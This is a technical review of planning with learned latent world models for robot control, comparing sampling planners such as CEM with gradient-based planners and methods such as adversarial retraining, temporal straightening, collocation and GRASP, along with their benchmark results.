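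Results for other sampling planners are mixed. One popular variant, iCEM, makes successive actions in a sample resemble each other, carries good sequences over from one search to the next and returns the best-scoring sequence it found. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) compares it with standard CEM on 96 block-pushing problems, with the same budget of 9,000 sequences. With DINO-WM, iCEM solved 71 problems and CEM solved 62. With JEPA-WM, iCEM solved 78 and CEM solved 68. Returning the best-scoring sequence evidently did no great harm there, but the comparison changes three features of the planner at once, and Tian and colleagues found few adversarial plans on PushT, a block-pushing task. The search caused 19 of iCEM's 25 failures with DINO-WM and 14 of its 18 with JEPA-WM.

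*Skill-JEPA* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for LeWM, with iCEM and MPPI doing worse than CEM on most tasks, again with 9,000 sequences per search. On TwoRoom, the best and worst sampling planners were 40 percentage points apart. The gap narrowed to 17 points when the planners sampled from a learned set of skills instead of raw actions. With these skills, a planner that picked the best of its initial samples without refining them was among the top planners on three tasks. The distribution a planner samples from can matter more than how it refines the samples.

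### Time, action dimension and horizon

Sampling requires many rollouts. Zhou and colleagues needed 53 seconds on one GPU to plan with DINO-WM using ten iterations of 100 sequences each. The released settings that Tian and colleagues describe use nine times as many sequences, 9,000 in total. Cai and colleagues count one gradient evaluation as three rollouts, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. By that measure, 100 gradient steps on a single plan take as much computation as 300 rollouts, a thirtieth of the 9,000. The difference in running time can be smaller, because a GPU can evaluate all the samples in an iteration at once but has to compute gradient steps one after another.

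Sampling becomes less efficient as the plan includes more actions, because a rollout gives only the predicted cost, while backpropagation gives its slope for every coordinate. If the predicted cost is roughly linear near the current plan, the best of 300 random steps achieves about 40% of the improvement of an equally long gradient step when the plan has 50 numbers, and about 9% when it has 1,000. Random steps exploit the model's error just as slowly, so sampling may seem robust partly because it optimises slowly, which would also delay real improvements.

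Bharadhwaj, Xie and Shkurti (2020), in *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization*, tested this in a toy environment where the planner used the true dynamics, so model error could not affect the results. The agent had to push a mass past a soft obstacle. When they increased the number of action dimensions from two to 20, CEM's total reward fell sharply. They had expected this drop for CEM but not for gradient descent. Each planner had only 20 sequences per iteration, far fewer than current systems use. With several hard obstacles, gradient descent got stuck instead, because the gradient jumps at each contact.

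Longer horizons add more action values to the plan and more predictions to each rollout. Psenka and colleagues ran CEM without replanning on a long-range version of PushT at five horizons. From the shortest horizon to the longest, its success rate fell from 61.4% to 2.8%, and the median time of its successful searches rose from 35 to 132 seconds. The drop in success could come from the harder search, accumulating prediction errors, or both. *Gradient-based Planning with World Models* (2023) gives heavy computation and poor scaling to many action dimensions as its reasons for abandoning CEM.

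### Adding gradient steps to sampled plans

Several planners use samples to find promising regions and gradients to improve the plans. In each iteration of CEM, Bharadhwaj and colleagues take one gradient step on every sampled sequence, then refit the distribution to the best of the improved sequences. They keep those best sequences and replace the rest with new samples. In the toy environment, this hybrid handled both the extra dimensions and the hard obstacles.

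Bharadhwaj and colleagues also tried the hybrid with PlaNet, a world model that learns from images and normally plans with CEM. The hybrid earned significantly more reward on Half-cheetah and a pendulum task, but the differences on four other control tasks were not significant. Each experiment had only three random seeds. They leave the effect of model error on their method to future work.

Taking a gradient step on every sample takes a lot of computation, so *CEM-GD* (Huang, Lale and colleagues, 2021) refines only the best sequence. At the start of an episode, the planner evaluates 15,000 samples to find a good region. At each later time step, it draws only 50, centred on the previous plan shifted forward by one action. It then takes ten gradient steps from the best sample, trying up to eight step sizes for each and accepting a step only if the predicted reward does not fall. This test relies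 on the model's prediction, so it cannot detect a step that exploits the model.

On Half-cheetah and a task where a simulated humanoid has to stand up, this planner did better with 50 samples per step than CEM did with 5,000. On two easier tasks, it did about as well as CEM, which gained little from using more than 500 samples. Using a hundredth of the samples reduced computation time by only about 25%.

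*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) reduces the sampling much further. A learned policy proposes five action sequences, and the planner mixes them with its previous plan and improves each with one gradient step. Spieler and Behnke count 15 evaluations of the world model per decision, compared with 9,216 for MPPI in TD-MPC2. The objective penalizes disagreement among several learned value estimates, to discourage plans whose value cannot be estimated reliably. Across 24 control tasks, the method could outperform MPPI. It did best with the stronger of two policies, so part of its success comes from good starting plans. Taking only one gradient step also limits how much the search can exploit the model.

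The newest hybrid, from October 2026, shows where such refinement helps. In each of four CEM iterations, Cai and colleagues draw 192 sequences, copy the eight best-scoring ones and take two short gradient steps on each copy. They add these copies to the original 192 and refit the distribution to the 32 best-scoring sequences. They compared this method with a CEM planner that uses the same budget to draw more samples, testing both on 52 trained TD-MPC2 models for 32 tasks.

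Refinement greatly lowered the predicted cost on ten models, which were singled out before the comparison. It raised the average return on these models by 67.8 points out of a possible 1,000. On the other 42, the average gain was 0.2 points, and some models did worse with refinement. Nine of the ten control a simulated dog or humanoid, whose plans have 114 and 63 numbers respectively. This fits the argument about dimension, but other features of these bodies could also explain the result. The gain on the ten models also depended on tuning, and was 44.9 points with the sampling width that suited plain CEM. A decision took 41 milliseconds with refinement and 8 without it.

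In an earlier comparison with plain CEM, refinement lowered the predicted cost on 51 of the 52 models but clearly improved control on far fewer. Cai and colleagues distinguish two reasons a planner may return a poor plan. It may miss a sequence with a lower predicted cost, or the model may rank the sequences wrongly. More samples and gradient steps can reduce only the first kind of failure. Correcting the second requires information from outside the model's objective.

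## The case for retraining the model

Training the model further is one way to bring in information from outside the objective. Agrawal and colleagues argue that gradient-based planning fails because of how researchers train world models, and that the planner can stay as it is. The December 2025 version of their study and the 2026 revision differ on how much missing data matters.

### Trained to predict, used for optimisation

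The next-state loss evaluates the model's predictions only at recorded actions and does not constrain how they change between those actions, so Agrawal and colleagues see "no particular reason" for the model's input gradients to be well behaved.

A lower next-state loss may not produce better plans, and a result from Tian and colleagues is consistent with this. Some layers of the public LeWM model for TwoRoom rescale their activations using stored averages. Recomputing those averages cut the validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012, but CEM's success rate went from 77% to 76% and its adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%.

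Agrawal and colleagues point to their PointMaze comparison, in which the gap between the model and the simulator grew during gradient descent but barely changed during CEM. However, PointMaze is a favorable task for CEM. Tian and colleagues found that CEM produced no adversarial plans there, compared with a rate of 52% on Wall.

### Retraining on the planner's own plans

The more obvious remedy is to show the model what its bad plans really do. Online World Modeling works as follows:

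1. Take a recorded trajectory and use its first and last states as start and goal.
2. Plan from start to goal by gradient descent through the current model.
3. Execute the planned actions in the simulator and encode every state they lead to.
4. Add the planned actions and these encoded states to a set of new training data.
5. Train the predictor on this set with the usual next-state loss, and return to step 1.

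The procedure resembles DAgger, an imitation learning method in which an expert corrects the learner in situations that its own behaviour leads to. Here the simulator provides the corrections.

Retraining the model requires a simulator, and simulators can be slow. Agrawal and colleagues found that 25 steps took 0.7 to 4.5 seconds in the three simulators and 0.03 seconds in DINO-WM. Wall has the slowest simulator, and executing its 1,920 plans one after another would take more than two hours. With the same procedure, a physical robot would have to carry out hundreds or thousands of plans that are likely to fail.

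### Retraining on worst-case perturbations

Adversarial World Modeling needs only the existing recordings. It borrows adversarial training from image classification, in which the network learns from inputs altered to make it fail. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E} \left[ \max_{\|\delta_z\|_\infty \le \epsilon_z,\; \|\delta_a\|_\infty \le \epsilon_a} \big\| f_\theta(z_t + \delta_z,\, a_t + \delta_a) - z_{t+1} \big\|^2 \right]$$

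The inner maximum is over shifts $\delta_z$ of the latent state and $\delta_a$ of the action, whose coordinates can change by at most $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_a$, respectively. For each recorded transition, the method searches for the shifts that make the prediction worst, then trains the predictor to output the recorded next state despite them.

Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so the method approximates it with a single sign step. It draws a random starting shift $\delta_0$ between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, computes the gradient of the prediction error there, and sets

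$$\delta = \text{clip}\big( \delta_0 + 1.25\,\epsilon \; \text{sign}(\nabla_\delta \text{ error}),\; -\epsilon,\; \epsilon \big)$$

Clipping moves any coordinate beyond the radius back to the edge. Because the step is longer than the radius, every coordinate ends up at least a quarter of $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the error, and on average five in eight end up at the edge. The model then receives an ordinary training update on the shifted inputs.

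The radii scale with the spread of the data. The settings for PushT are 0.02 for actions and 0.05 for image features, and those for PointMaze and Wall are four times as large. The implementation applies the action shift to the action's embedding, which is the vector the network first converts the action into.

Each update needs two backward passes instead of the usual one. Agrawal and colleagues also tried stronger attacks of two and three steps. Three steps lengthened an epoch on PointMaze from 120 to 201 minutes, but the success rate with replanning stayed at 94%. Results for single plans were erratic. Two steps raised the success rate from 70% to 80% on PointMaze but lowered it from 34% to 8% on Wall.

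### A target that stays where it was

The method pairs the shifted action $a_t + \delta_a$ with the target $z_{t+1}$, which is the outcome of the original action $a_t$. Reusing a label this way is harmless in image classification, because a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat. But a slightly different push generally moves a block to a slightly different place, and a planner must predict that difference. The training labels are therefore slightly wrong, in a way that biases the model toward ignoring the action.

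A linear example gives an idea of the cost. Suppose the next state is $z + ba$, the recorded actions have mean zero and standard deviation $s$, and training shifts each action up or down at random by $\eta$ without changing the target. The slope that minimises the squared error is

$$\beta = b \, \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \eta^2}$$

The model loses little sensitivity at small radii. It underestimates the effect of an action by 0.6% when $\eta = 0.08s$ and by 4% when $\eta = 0.2s$, but by half when $\eta = s$. These figures are only a rough guide because adversarial shifts depend on the action and on the model.

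A neural network can also fit the shifted data in a worse way than a straight line can, by keeping its prediction constant around each recorded action and changing it only in between. The planner would then find flat regions around the recorded actions. The recorded actions are sparse enough to allow this, since an action block in PushT has ten numbers and few recordings start from nearly the same state.

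Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, examined how models respond to small changes in the action. They took 10,000 recorded transitions per task, held the state and the recorded next state fixed, and moved each action one gradient step to lower the prediction error. For LeWM and a related model, they often found a nearby action with a lower error than the recorded action. When they executed such actions, the system ended up farther from the recorded outcome. A planner with that outcome as its goal would pick the worse action, so each case is a one-step adversarial plan.

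Their remedy adds a term to the training loss. Write $E(a) = \| f_\theta(z_t, a) - z_{t+1} \|^2$ for the prediction error under action $a$, and $\hat a_t$ for the nearby action that the gradient step finds. The term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACA}} = \max\Big(0,\; \text{mean}\big[ E(a_t) - E(\hat a_t) \big] \Big)$$

where the mean runs over a training batch. Adversarial World Modeling looks for shifts that raise the error and trains them away. This term looks for shifts that lower it, and penalises the model when the altered actions fit the recorded outcomes better than the real ones do. It does not guarantee sensitivity either, because a model that ignored actions altogether would have equal errors and pay no penalty. Only the ordinary loss rules that out.

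With the extra term, LeWM's success rate rose from 67% to 72% on Reacher, from 59% to 65% on Cube and from 81% to 83% on PushT. Wang, Gao and colleagues planned only with CEM, so these gains do not show whether the term also improves the gradients a planner would follow.

### Results with gradient-based planning

Agrawal and colleagues started from the public DINO-WM models and compared planning before and after retraining. The table gives the revision's results, all with replanning. Gradient planning uses Adam. In the Rope and Granular tasks, a robot arm pushes a rope or about a hundred small particles into a target shape. Scores for these two tasks run from 0 to 100 and measure how well the final shape matches the target. The other figures are success rates in percent.

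| Task | Gradient, original model | Gradient, online retraining | Gradient, adversarial retraining | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 ± 9 | 76 ± 8 | 92 ± 6 | 92 ± 3 |
| PointMaze | 68 ± 11 | 88 ± 5 | 98 ± 3 | 92 ± 6 |
| Wall | 80 ± 12 | 80 ± 12 | 96 ± 3 | 82 ± 10 |
| Reacher | 42 ± 9 | – | 76 ± 4 | 66 ± 7 |
| Rope (score) | 18 ± 3 | – | 39 ± 4 | 39 ± 7 |
| Granular (score) | 74 ± 3 | – | 79 ± 2 | 80 ± 2 |

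Adversarial retraining improved gradient planning on every task, so that it matched or nearly matched CEM. Gradient planning took about a tenth as long as CEM.

Each mean comes from 50 problems, and the error bars are standard deviations across three batches of 16, so they reflect differences between problems but not between training runs. Of the 50 problems, the retrained model solved eight more on PushT and Wall, 15 more on PointMaze and 17 more on Reacher. The last two gains are too large to be due to chance. The retrained model beat CEM by only three problems on PointMaze and five on Reacher, which chance could easily produce.

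The first version of the study reports results for single plans, which are the stricter test. Adversarial retraining raised the success rate of single plans made with Adam from 54% to 82% on PushT, from 24% to 70% on PointMaze and from 10% to 34% on Wall. CEM with the original model reached 78% on PushT and 90% on PointMaze, so Adam with the retrained model overtook it on PushT but remained well behind on PointMaze.

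CEM can also use the retrained models. With replanning and the first version of these models, CEM scores 92% on PushT, 98% on PointMaze and 94% on Wall. Adam scores the same on PushT and Wall, and 94% on PointMaze. Gradient descent's remaining advantage when both planners use the better model is speed.

The method also helped LeWM, though less. One epoch of adversarial retraining raised its success rate with gradient planning from 72% to 82% on PushT and from 74% to 80% on Wall.

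The revision includes a test with many more action dimensions, based on Nymeria, a dataset of first-person video and motion capture. Each action has 48 numbers, which describe how the pelvis and 15 joints move from one pose to the next. CEM had 1,280 rollouts per search and the gradient planner had 50 steps, equivalent to 150 rollouts if a gradient evaluation counts as three. Nobody can rerun a recording with different actions, so the test compares the final pose of a plan with the recorded pose. This can show whether a planner works with many action dimensions, but not whether its plan would fail when executed.

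On Wall, some of the improvement may come from the additional training rather than the perturbations. In an ablation, Agrawal and colleagues varied the scale of the shifts from zero to a full standard deviation. With replanning, the scale of the action shifts made no consistent difference to success, while large shifts of the image features could reduce success badly. The grid included zero for both scales, which amounts to training longer on the recordings without perturbation. However, a control for CEM suggests that extra training alone does little for single plans. After Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the Wall model on its original, faulty position labels, CEM solved 42% of 50 problems, close to the 39% it solved with the released model on a larger set of 148. The same fine-tuning with corrected labels gave 84% on the 50 problems.

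Robustness to small shifts in the latent state also does not make the whole system robust. In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) attacked the adversarially retrained DINO-WM through its camera images. By changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, they moved the encoding most of the way towards that of a different state. They also prove that no predictor can correct such an error when the encoder gives two different states the same latent vector. An attacker who alters images is a different threat from a planner that alters actions, but the experiment shows that latent states can move much farther than the small radii used in retraining. A long rollout may move them that far without any attacker.

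Rathbun and colleagues then used their own method to train predictors on half clean and half adversarial data. Robustness to altered images improved little or not at all, and success on clean images clearly fell. Adversarial training of a predictor does not always help, and whether it does probably depends on the type and size of the perturbations.

### Why the planner's own data did not help

With replanning, Online World Modeling improved success on PointMaze and left it unchanged on PushT and Wall. For single plans made with Adam, the first version reports that success after retraining fell from 54% to 52% on PushT and from 24% to 14% on PointMaze, but rose from 10% to 18% on Wall.

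Yet the first version presented the method as a success at closing the gap between training and planning. It measured the error of individual predictions along a plan,

$$\Delta_t = \big\| f_\theta(E(o_t), a_t) - E(o_{t+1}) \big\|^2$$

where $o_t$ and $o_{t+1}$ are the images from the simulator before and after action $a_t$. It then compared the average on recorded trajectories with the average on planned ones. On PushT the original DINO-WM was less accurate on planned trajectories, and after either kind of retraining it no longer was. Wall gave the same result for the retrained models. For the online method on PointMaze the errors were too small to tell.

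The revision instead measures the model-simulator gap and finds that online retraining did not reduce it. Both findings can be true. $\Delta_t$ starts every prediction from a real state, so errors never accumulate, and it counts optimistic and pessimistic errors alike. The model-simulator gap covers the whole rollout and depends on whether the search has found a plan whose predicted outcome is too favourable. A comparison of averages can also improve because the model has become less accurate on the recorded trajectories. The model-simulator gap is more relevant to planning.

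Online retraining corrects the model's predictions for the plans found by the last search, but the next search runs on the changed model and can find new errors between the corrected points. Adversarial retraining helped much more, even though it adds no new outcomes to the training data. This suggests that the roughness of the predicted cost matters more than gaps in coverage.

Agrawal and colleagues support this with plots of the predicted cost on PushT. They computed the cost on a 50 by 50 grid in the plane through three action sequences: the recorded one and the plans found with the original and retrained models. After adversarial retraining, the surface was smoother and had a wider basin around the recorded actions. Each plot shows only two directions out of the 50 in which a plan can change, and the plane depends on where the two searches ended.

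The comparison between the two methods was not quite even. The online method used 6,000 trajectories for PushT and 500 for PointMaze, while the adversarial method used the full datasets of about 20,000 and 2,000. On Wall, both used 1,920, but the adversarial method trained for two epochs and the online method for one. The online method might have performed better with more simulator data.

New data can help when the model was trained on little. Wang, Gao and colleagues trained models on 5% of the recordings for Reacher and Cube, and twice during training they collected new data by executing nearby actions that the model had wrongly favoured. These models planned better than models trained without new data. They also planned better than models given the same number of random perturbations from the same starting states, so the choice of actions mattered as well as the quantity of data.

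### Straighter paths in latent space

Even a model that predicts perfectly can give a planner poor gradients. The planner minimises the straight-line distance to the goal in latent space, but the agent can only follow paths that the environment allows. If a good path increases this distance before reducing it, gradient descent may get stuck.

Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, train the representation to avoid such curves. They take the displacements $v_t = z_{t+1} - z_t$ and $v_{t+1} = z_{t+2} - z_{t+1}$ between three successive latent states and penalise the angle between them:

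$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \left( 1 - \frac{v_t \cdot v_{t+1}}{\|v_t\| \, \|v_{t+1}\|} \right)$$

Straightening requires a trainable encoder. This is either an encoder trained from scratch or the frozen DINOv2 encoder with a small trainable network, called a projector, on top. The projector reduces the 384 numbers at each image position to eight. After straightening, distances in latent space on PointMaze closely matched the number of steps needed to reach the target, even though the training trajectories were inefficient.

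They also prove a result for linear dynamics, $z_{t+1} = A z_t + B a_t$. It concerns the condition number of the planning problem, which is the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest curvature of the cost. The number of gradient steps needed grows roughly in proportion to it. If $A$ differs from the identity matrix by at most $\varepsilon$, then over $K$ steps

$$\kappa \;\le\; \kappa(B)^2 \left( \frac{1 + \varepsilon}{1 - \varepsilon} \right)^{2(K-1)}$$

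where $\kappa(B)$ is the condition number of $B$ itself. For $K = 5$, the second factor is about 5 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about 140 when $\varepsilon = 0.3$. So straighter dynamics allow much faster convergence. But the theorem is about minimising the predicted cost, and model error does not appear in it. A better-conditioned search could also reach a spurious minimum faster, so the case for the method rests on plans executed in the simulator.

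The table gives the success rates, in percent, of single plans found by gradient descent. PointMaze appears in two layouts.

| Task | DINOv2 features | With projector | With projector and straightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 53 | 80 | 91 |
| PointMaze, U-shaped | 35 | 44 | 94 |
| PointMaze, medium | 41 | 72 | 83 |
| PushT | 56 | 70 | 77 |

On the U-shaped maze, most of the improvement came from the straightening penalty. On the other three tasks, about two-thirds or more came from the projector alone. Wang, Bounou and colleagues attribute the projector's share to implicit straightening, since training an encoder to produce latent states that can be predicted from earlier ones already reduces curvature. The projector also makes the latent state 48 times smaller, which may itself help.

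Straightening also helped CEM, which still solved more problems overall than gradient descent but took much longer. With goals 50 steps away instead of 25, the benefit depended on the task. Success with replanning rose from 65% to 88% on the medium maze, but on PushT it was 27% with the original features and 24% with the projector and straightening. In some PushT failures, the predicted rollout no longer matched the simulator.

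Results for LeWM give more reason to doubt that improving the latent geometry is enough by itself. LeWM's training loss spreads latent states evenly, which should make the space smooth. Yet *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2026) reports that planning with LeWM by gradient descent solved only 2.5% to 32% of the problems on four tasks, while the best sampling planner solved at least 70% on each. A small network that outputs the next action directly from the current and goal states matched or beat CEM in seven of eight comparisons. The latent states evidently contained enough information to choose good actions, but gradient descent through the predictor often failed to find them.

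The optimiser accounts for part of the gradient planner's poor results. Nguyen and colleagues used 30 steps of plain gradient descent at the default step size. Agrawal and colleagues used 100 steps of Adam, replanned more often, and reached 72% on PushT with LeWM before any adversarial retraining. Poor results from a gradient planner can therefore be due to its settings as much as to the model.

Straightness is an unreliable guide to planning success. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) adds the curvature penalty to LeWM and finds clearer gains on Cube and TwoRoom than on PushT, where LeWM's trajectories straighten without it. But *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) compares several models on 100 Cube trajectories and finds that LeWM has the highest straightness score despite its lower planning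 success.

All of these methods need the training data and require retraining each model. Psenka and colleagues leave the model as it is and change the planner instead.

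## The case for changing how gradients pass through the model

Psenka and colleagues based their planner, GRASP (Gradient RelAxed Stochastic Planner), on the view that a world model's gradients are useful but are passed back to the actions in a bad way. Ordinary gradient planning backpropagates the final cost through every state of the rollout. GRASP instead splits the rollout into single predictions and, for most of the search, uses only the gradient from each prediction to its own action. In their conference presentation, *GRASP*, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues describe state gradients, unlike action gradients, as untrustworthy.

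### Exploding and vanishing gradients

In a rollout of $H$ predictions, the gradient for the first action contains a product of $H-1$ state Jacobians. To see what such a product does, take a system whose state is a single number, where each step multiplies the state by $\lambda$ and adds the action. A small change to the first action then changes the final state by $\lambda^{H-1}$ times as much:

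| Predictions | $\lambda = 0.8$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.41 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 25 | 0.005 | 1 | 79 |
| 50 | 0.00002 | 1 | 7,600 |

The last action always has an effect of 1. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and 50 predictions, gradient descent hardly moves the first action. With $\lambda = 1.2$, a step size that suits the last action moves the first action much too far. A latent state with thousands of coordinates can shrink in some directions and grow in others, so a single plan can have both problems.

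The squared-distance cost makes the imbalance worse. For linear dynamics, Psenka and colleagues prove that if one direction of the state grows by a factor of $\lambda$ per step and actions push the state in that direction with strength $\mu$, the cost's largest curvature over $H$ predictions is at least $2\mu^2\lambda^{2(H-1)}$. With $\lambda = 1.2$, $\mu = 1$ and $H = 50$, this bound is about 115 million, and gradient descent becomes unstable at any step size above about 0.00000002. The argument applies mainly to long plans. Many planners for image-based models stop at five predictions, where the same system only doubles the effect of the first action.

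Researchers ran into bad gradients well before the current world models. In *PIPPS* (2019), Parmas and colleagues moved the parameters of a cart-pole controller along a random line and plotted the objective and its gradient. The gradient varied wildly even though they reused the same random numbers at every point, so they attributed the variation to the dynamics and named it "the curse of chaos". Metz and colleagues described the same failure in recurrent networks, physics simulation and learned optimisers in *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021). They point out that a correctly computed gradient can still be useless for optimisation.

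Contact between objects causes a different problem, which Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) analysed in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* Suppose the cost is 1 if a push misses a block and 0 if it hits. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so averaging it over random pushes gives zero, even though pushes aimed closer to the block hit it more often. Comparing the costs of random pushes, as a sampling method does, reveals the difference. Suh and colleagues propose a weighted mixture of the slope-based and cost-based estimates. A follow-up, *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026), also says that the slope-based estimate usually varies less but that jumps can bias it.

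Exploding gradients remain a practical problem. *∇Mimic* (2026) describes training a humanoid controller with exact gradients from a simulator. In the update that stopped one training run, one of 131,072 samples had a gradient 2.2 billion times the median. Scaling down the whole batch of gradients to limit that one would have reduced all the others to almost zero. Long rollouts do not always make gradients explode. In *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026), a survey of differentiable simulators, a chain bounces off a single wall and flies away, and the spread of its gradients stops growing after forty steps.

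Chaotic dynamics and contact can degrade gradients even when the model is perfect. They explain why a search fails to find a good plan, but a plan is adversarial only if the model also mispredicts its outcome.

Changing the network's architecture can shorten the path that gradients take. Ma, Ni and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* that the usual transformer world models produce "circuitous gradient paths", even though transformers carry gradients well over long sequences. Their alternative, Actions World Models, gives gradients a more direct path and led to better controllers on long tasks, but it requires training a new model. The straightening method of Wang, Bounou and colleagues also changes the model, and it improves the conditioning of the same product.

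### States as free variables

Collocation, an old method from optimal control, avoids the long product without changing the model. Planners that optimise only the actions and compute the states by rollout are called shooting methods. A collocation planner treats the states along the path as unknowns too, and requires each one to follow from the one before:

$$\max_{z_{2:H+1},\, a_{1:H}} \; \sum_t r(z_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_{t+1} = f_\theta(z_t, a_t)$$

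Here $r$ is a learned prediction of the reward. Each constraint links only two neighbouring states, so no gradient has to pass through the whole rollout.

Rybkin, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Latent-Space Collocation*, applied this idea to world models that learn from images. They optimise latent states rather than pixels because almost any change to an image's pixels produces something no camera would record. Their planner, LatCo, puts a weight on each violation of the dynamics. The weights start low, so the planner first finds states with high reward, even if no action could reach them. The weight on each violation grows while that violation exceeds a small tolerance, until the states follow the model.

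In one task, a robot arm has to pick up a stick and push a thermos with it. Early in the search, the stick in the plan flies through the air with nothing holding it. Later steps turn this into a feasible plan in which the arm picks up the stick. A shooting planner would first have to find the grasp by chance, because the reward comes only when the thermos reaches its target.

LatCo solved this task in 37% of attempts, with a large spread between runs, while three shooting planners each succeeded in 1% or fewer. On a simpler reaching task with a similar all-or-nothing reward, LatCo succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 20% for CEM and 8% for gradient descent on the actions. When Rybkin and colleagues removed LatCo's initial freedom to violate the dynamics, its success on a button-pressing task fell from 55% to 38%. Results were mixed on tasks whose rewards guide the agent throughout. LatCo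 scored highest at making a four-legged body walk, with 121 against 101 for gradient descent on the actions, but on a two-joint reaching task it scored 559 against 756 for gradient descent.

These results come from executing the plans, but the agent replanned during episodes and the model kept learning from them. If a plan exploited an error in the model, the failed attempt became training data. The experiments therefore do not show how often LatCo's individual plans would fail with a fixed model.

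Psenka and colleagues prove that free states remove the exploding curvature. For linear dynamics $z_{t+1} = A z_t + B a_t$, with the goal fixed as the last state, the steepest curvature of the summed squared violations is less than

$$6\,\big(1 + \|A\|^2 + \|B\|^2\big)$$

at any horizon. In the example with $\lambda = 1.2$, this bound is about 21, compared with at least 115 million for the rollout at 50 predictions. The theorem does not bound the shallowest curvature, which also affects how fast gradient descent converges.

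### Adversarial states

Free states give the optimiser much more to exploit. A latent state in DINO-WM has 14 × 14 × 384 = 75,264 numbers, while a block of five PushT actions has ten. Encodings of real images occupy only a thin part of that space. The training data cover what happens along this part, but don't determine how the model's predictions should change when a state moves off it.

That is how Psenka and colleagues explain why slightly altered states could make the model predict arrival at the goal in one step. Their attack solves

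$$\min_{\delta} \; \big\| f_\theta(z + \delta,\, 0) - z_g \big\|^2$$

by gradient descent, starting from $\delta = 0$.

A collocation planner can make the same change while planning. Suppose the model magnifies changes a hundredfold in some direction off the manifold. Shifting a free state by 0.01 in that direction moves the next prediction by 1, which might be all the remaining distance to the goal. The optimiser incurs very little penalty for this shift, because it adds only 0.0001 to the squared violation of the dynamics.

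Such a plan usually fails in an ordinary rollout of its actions because the rollout does not include the shift, so the plan does not yet count as adversarial. A planner with free states can have both problems, but it can detect the shifted states using the model alone.

A search over free states can also get stuck. Psenka and colleagues show a case in which every transition in a plan is consistent with the model except one in the middle, where the state makes an impossible jump. No small change to the states or the actions shrinks the jump, so the search stops there.

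### How GRASP plans

GRASP keeps the free states, which Psenka and colleagues call virtual states, but prevents the optimiser from tuning them to fool the model. Write $s_t$ for the virtual states, with $s_1$ fixed at the encoding of the current image and $s_{H+1}$ at the goal $z_g$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \big\| f_\theta(\bar s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \big\|^2 \;+\; \gamma \sum_{t=1}^{H} \big\| f_\theta(\bar s_t, a_t) - z_g \big\|^2$$

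The bar marks a stop-gradient: the model receives the virtual state as usual, but backpropagation treats it as a constant. The search then runs as follows:

1. Place the virtual states on the straight line between the start and the goal in latent space, add noise, and set all actions to zero.
2. Predict one step ahead from every virtual state, all in parallel.
3. Move each free virtual state towards the prediction from the state before it, and add Gaussian noise.
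4. Change each action by gradient descent, so that its prediction moves closer to the next virtual state and to the goal.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. After every 100 repetitions on PushT, take 25 steps of ordinary gradient descent on the actions, through the full rollout.

Because of the stop-gradient, the optimizer moves each virtual state only towards the model's prediction from the previous state. It cannot make small changes to a state to improve the next prediction, and adversarial states depend on such changes.

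The goal term makes up for what the stop-gradient removes. Without it, the virtual states would settle on the states the model predicts from the current actions, and only the last action would be pulled towards the goal. The term pulls every action towards the goal, but this makes the planner greedy. Psenka and colleagues prove that when the dynamics are linear and the search uses no noise or full-gradient steps, it converges at a rate that does not depend on the horizon. It converges to the plan in which each action brings the state as close to the goal as a single step can. Such a plan is little use to an agent that must first move away from its target to reach a door.

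GRASP therefore relies on noise to find detours. Step 3 keeps pulling each virtual state back toward its prediction, so the noise forms a cloud of constant width around that prediction. If the planner added noise to a rollout instead, the noise in each state would carry over to the next, and the trajectory could drift far from the current plan.

### What the theorem rules out

A better loss might seem able to do without state gradients altogether. Psenka and colleagues prove that it cannot. Informally, no smooth loss computed from the states, the actions and the model's one-step predictions can have both of these properties for every smooth model:

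- its minimisers are exactly the trajectories that follow the model and end at the goal;
- its gradient with respect to the virtual states does not depend on the model's state Jacobians.

The proof uses a plan of two steps. Suppose two models predict the same result for every first action, with one action leading to state A and another to state B. The models differ on a certain second action, which leads to the goal from A but not from B in the first model, and from B but not from A in the second. If the loss depended on the second prediction, the chain rule would bring that prediction's state Jacobian into the gradient, which would violate the second property. The loss therefore cannot depend on the second prediction, so it is the same function for both models. But the two models need different plans, so the loss's minimisers are wrong for at least one of them.

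GRASP makes this tradeoff. Its stop-gradient steps can converge to something other than a feasible plan that reaches the goal, and the ordinary steps, which do use the state Jacobians, have to correct that. The theorem concerns only consistency with the model, and a trajectory can follow the model exactly and still be an adversarial plan.

### Results on long plans

Psenka and colleagues tested single plans on a long-range version of PushT with a DINO-WM model, using 500 problems per setting. The table gives success rates in percent, with the median time of successful searches in brackets.

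| Horizon (steps) | CEM | Gradient descent | LatCo | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61.4 (35 s) | 51.0 (18 s) | 15.0 (598 s) | 59.0 (9 s) |
| 50 | 30.2 (96 s) | 37.6 (76 s) | 4.2 (1,115 s) | 43.4 (15 s) |
| 60 | 7.2 (83 s) | 16.4 (147 s) | 2.0 (232 s) | 26.2 (49 s) |
| 70 | 7.8 (156 s) | 12.0 (103 s) | 0 | 16.0 (80 s) |
| 80 | 2.8 (132 s) | 6.4 (161 s) | 0 | 10.4 (59 s) |
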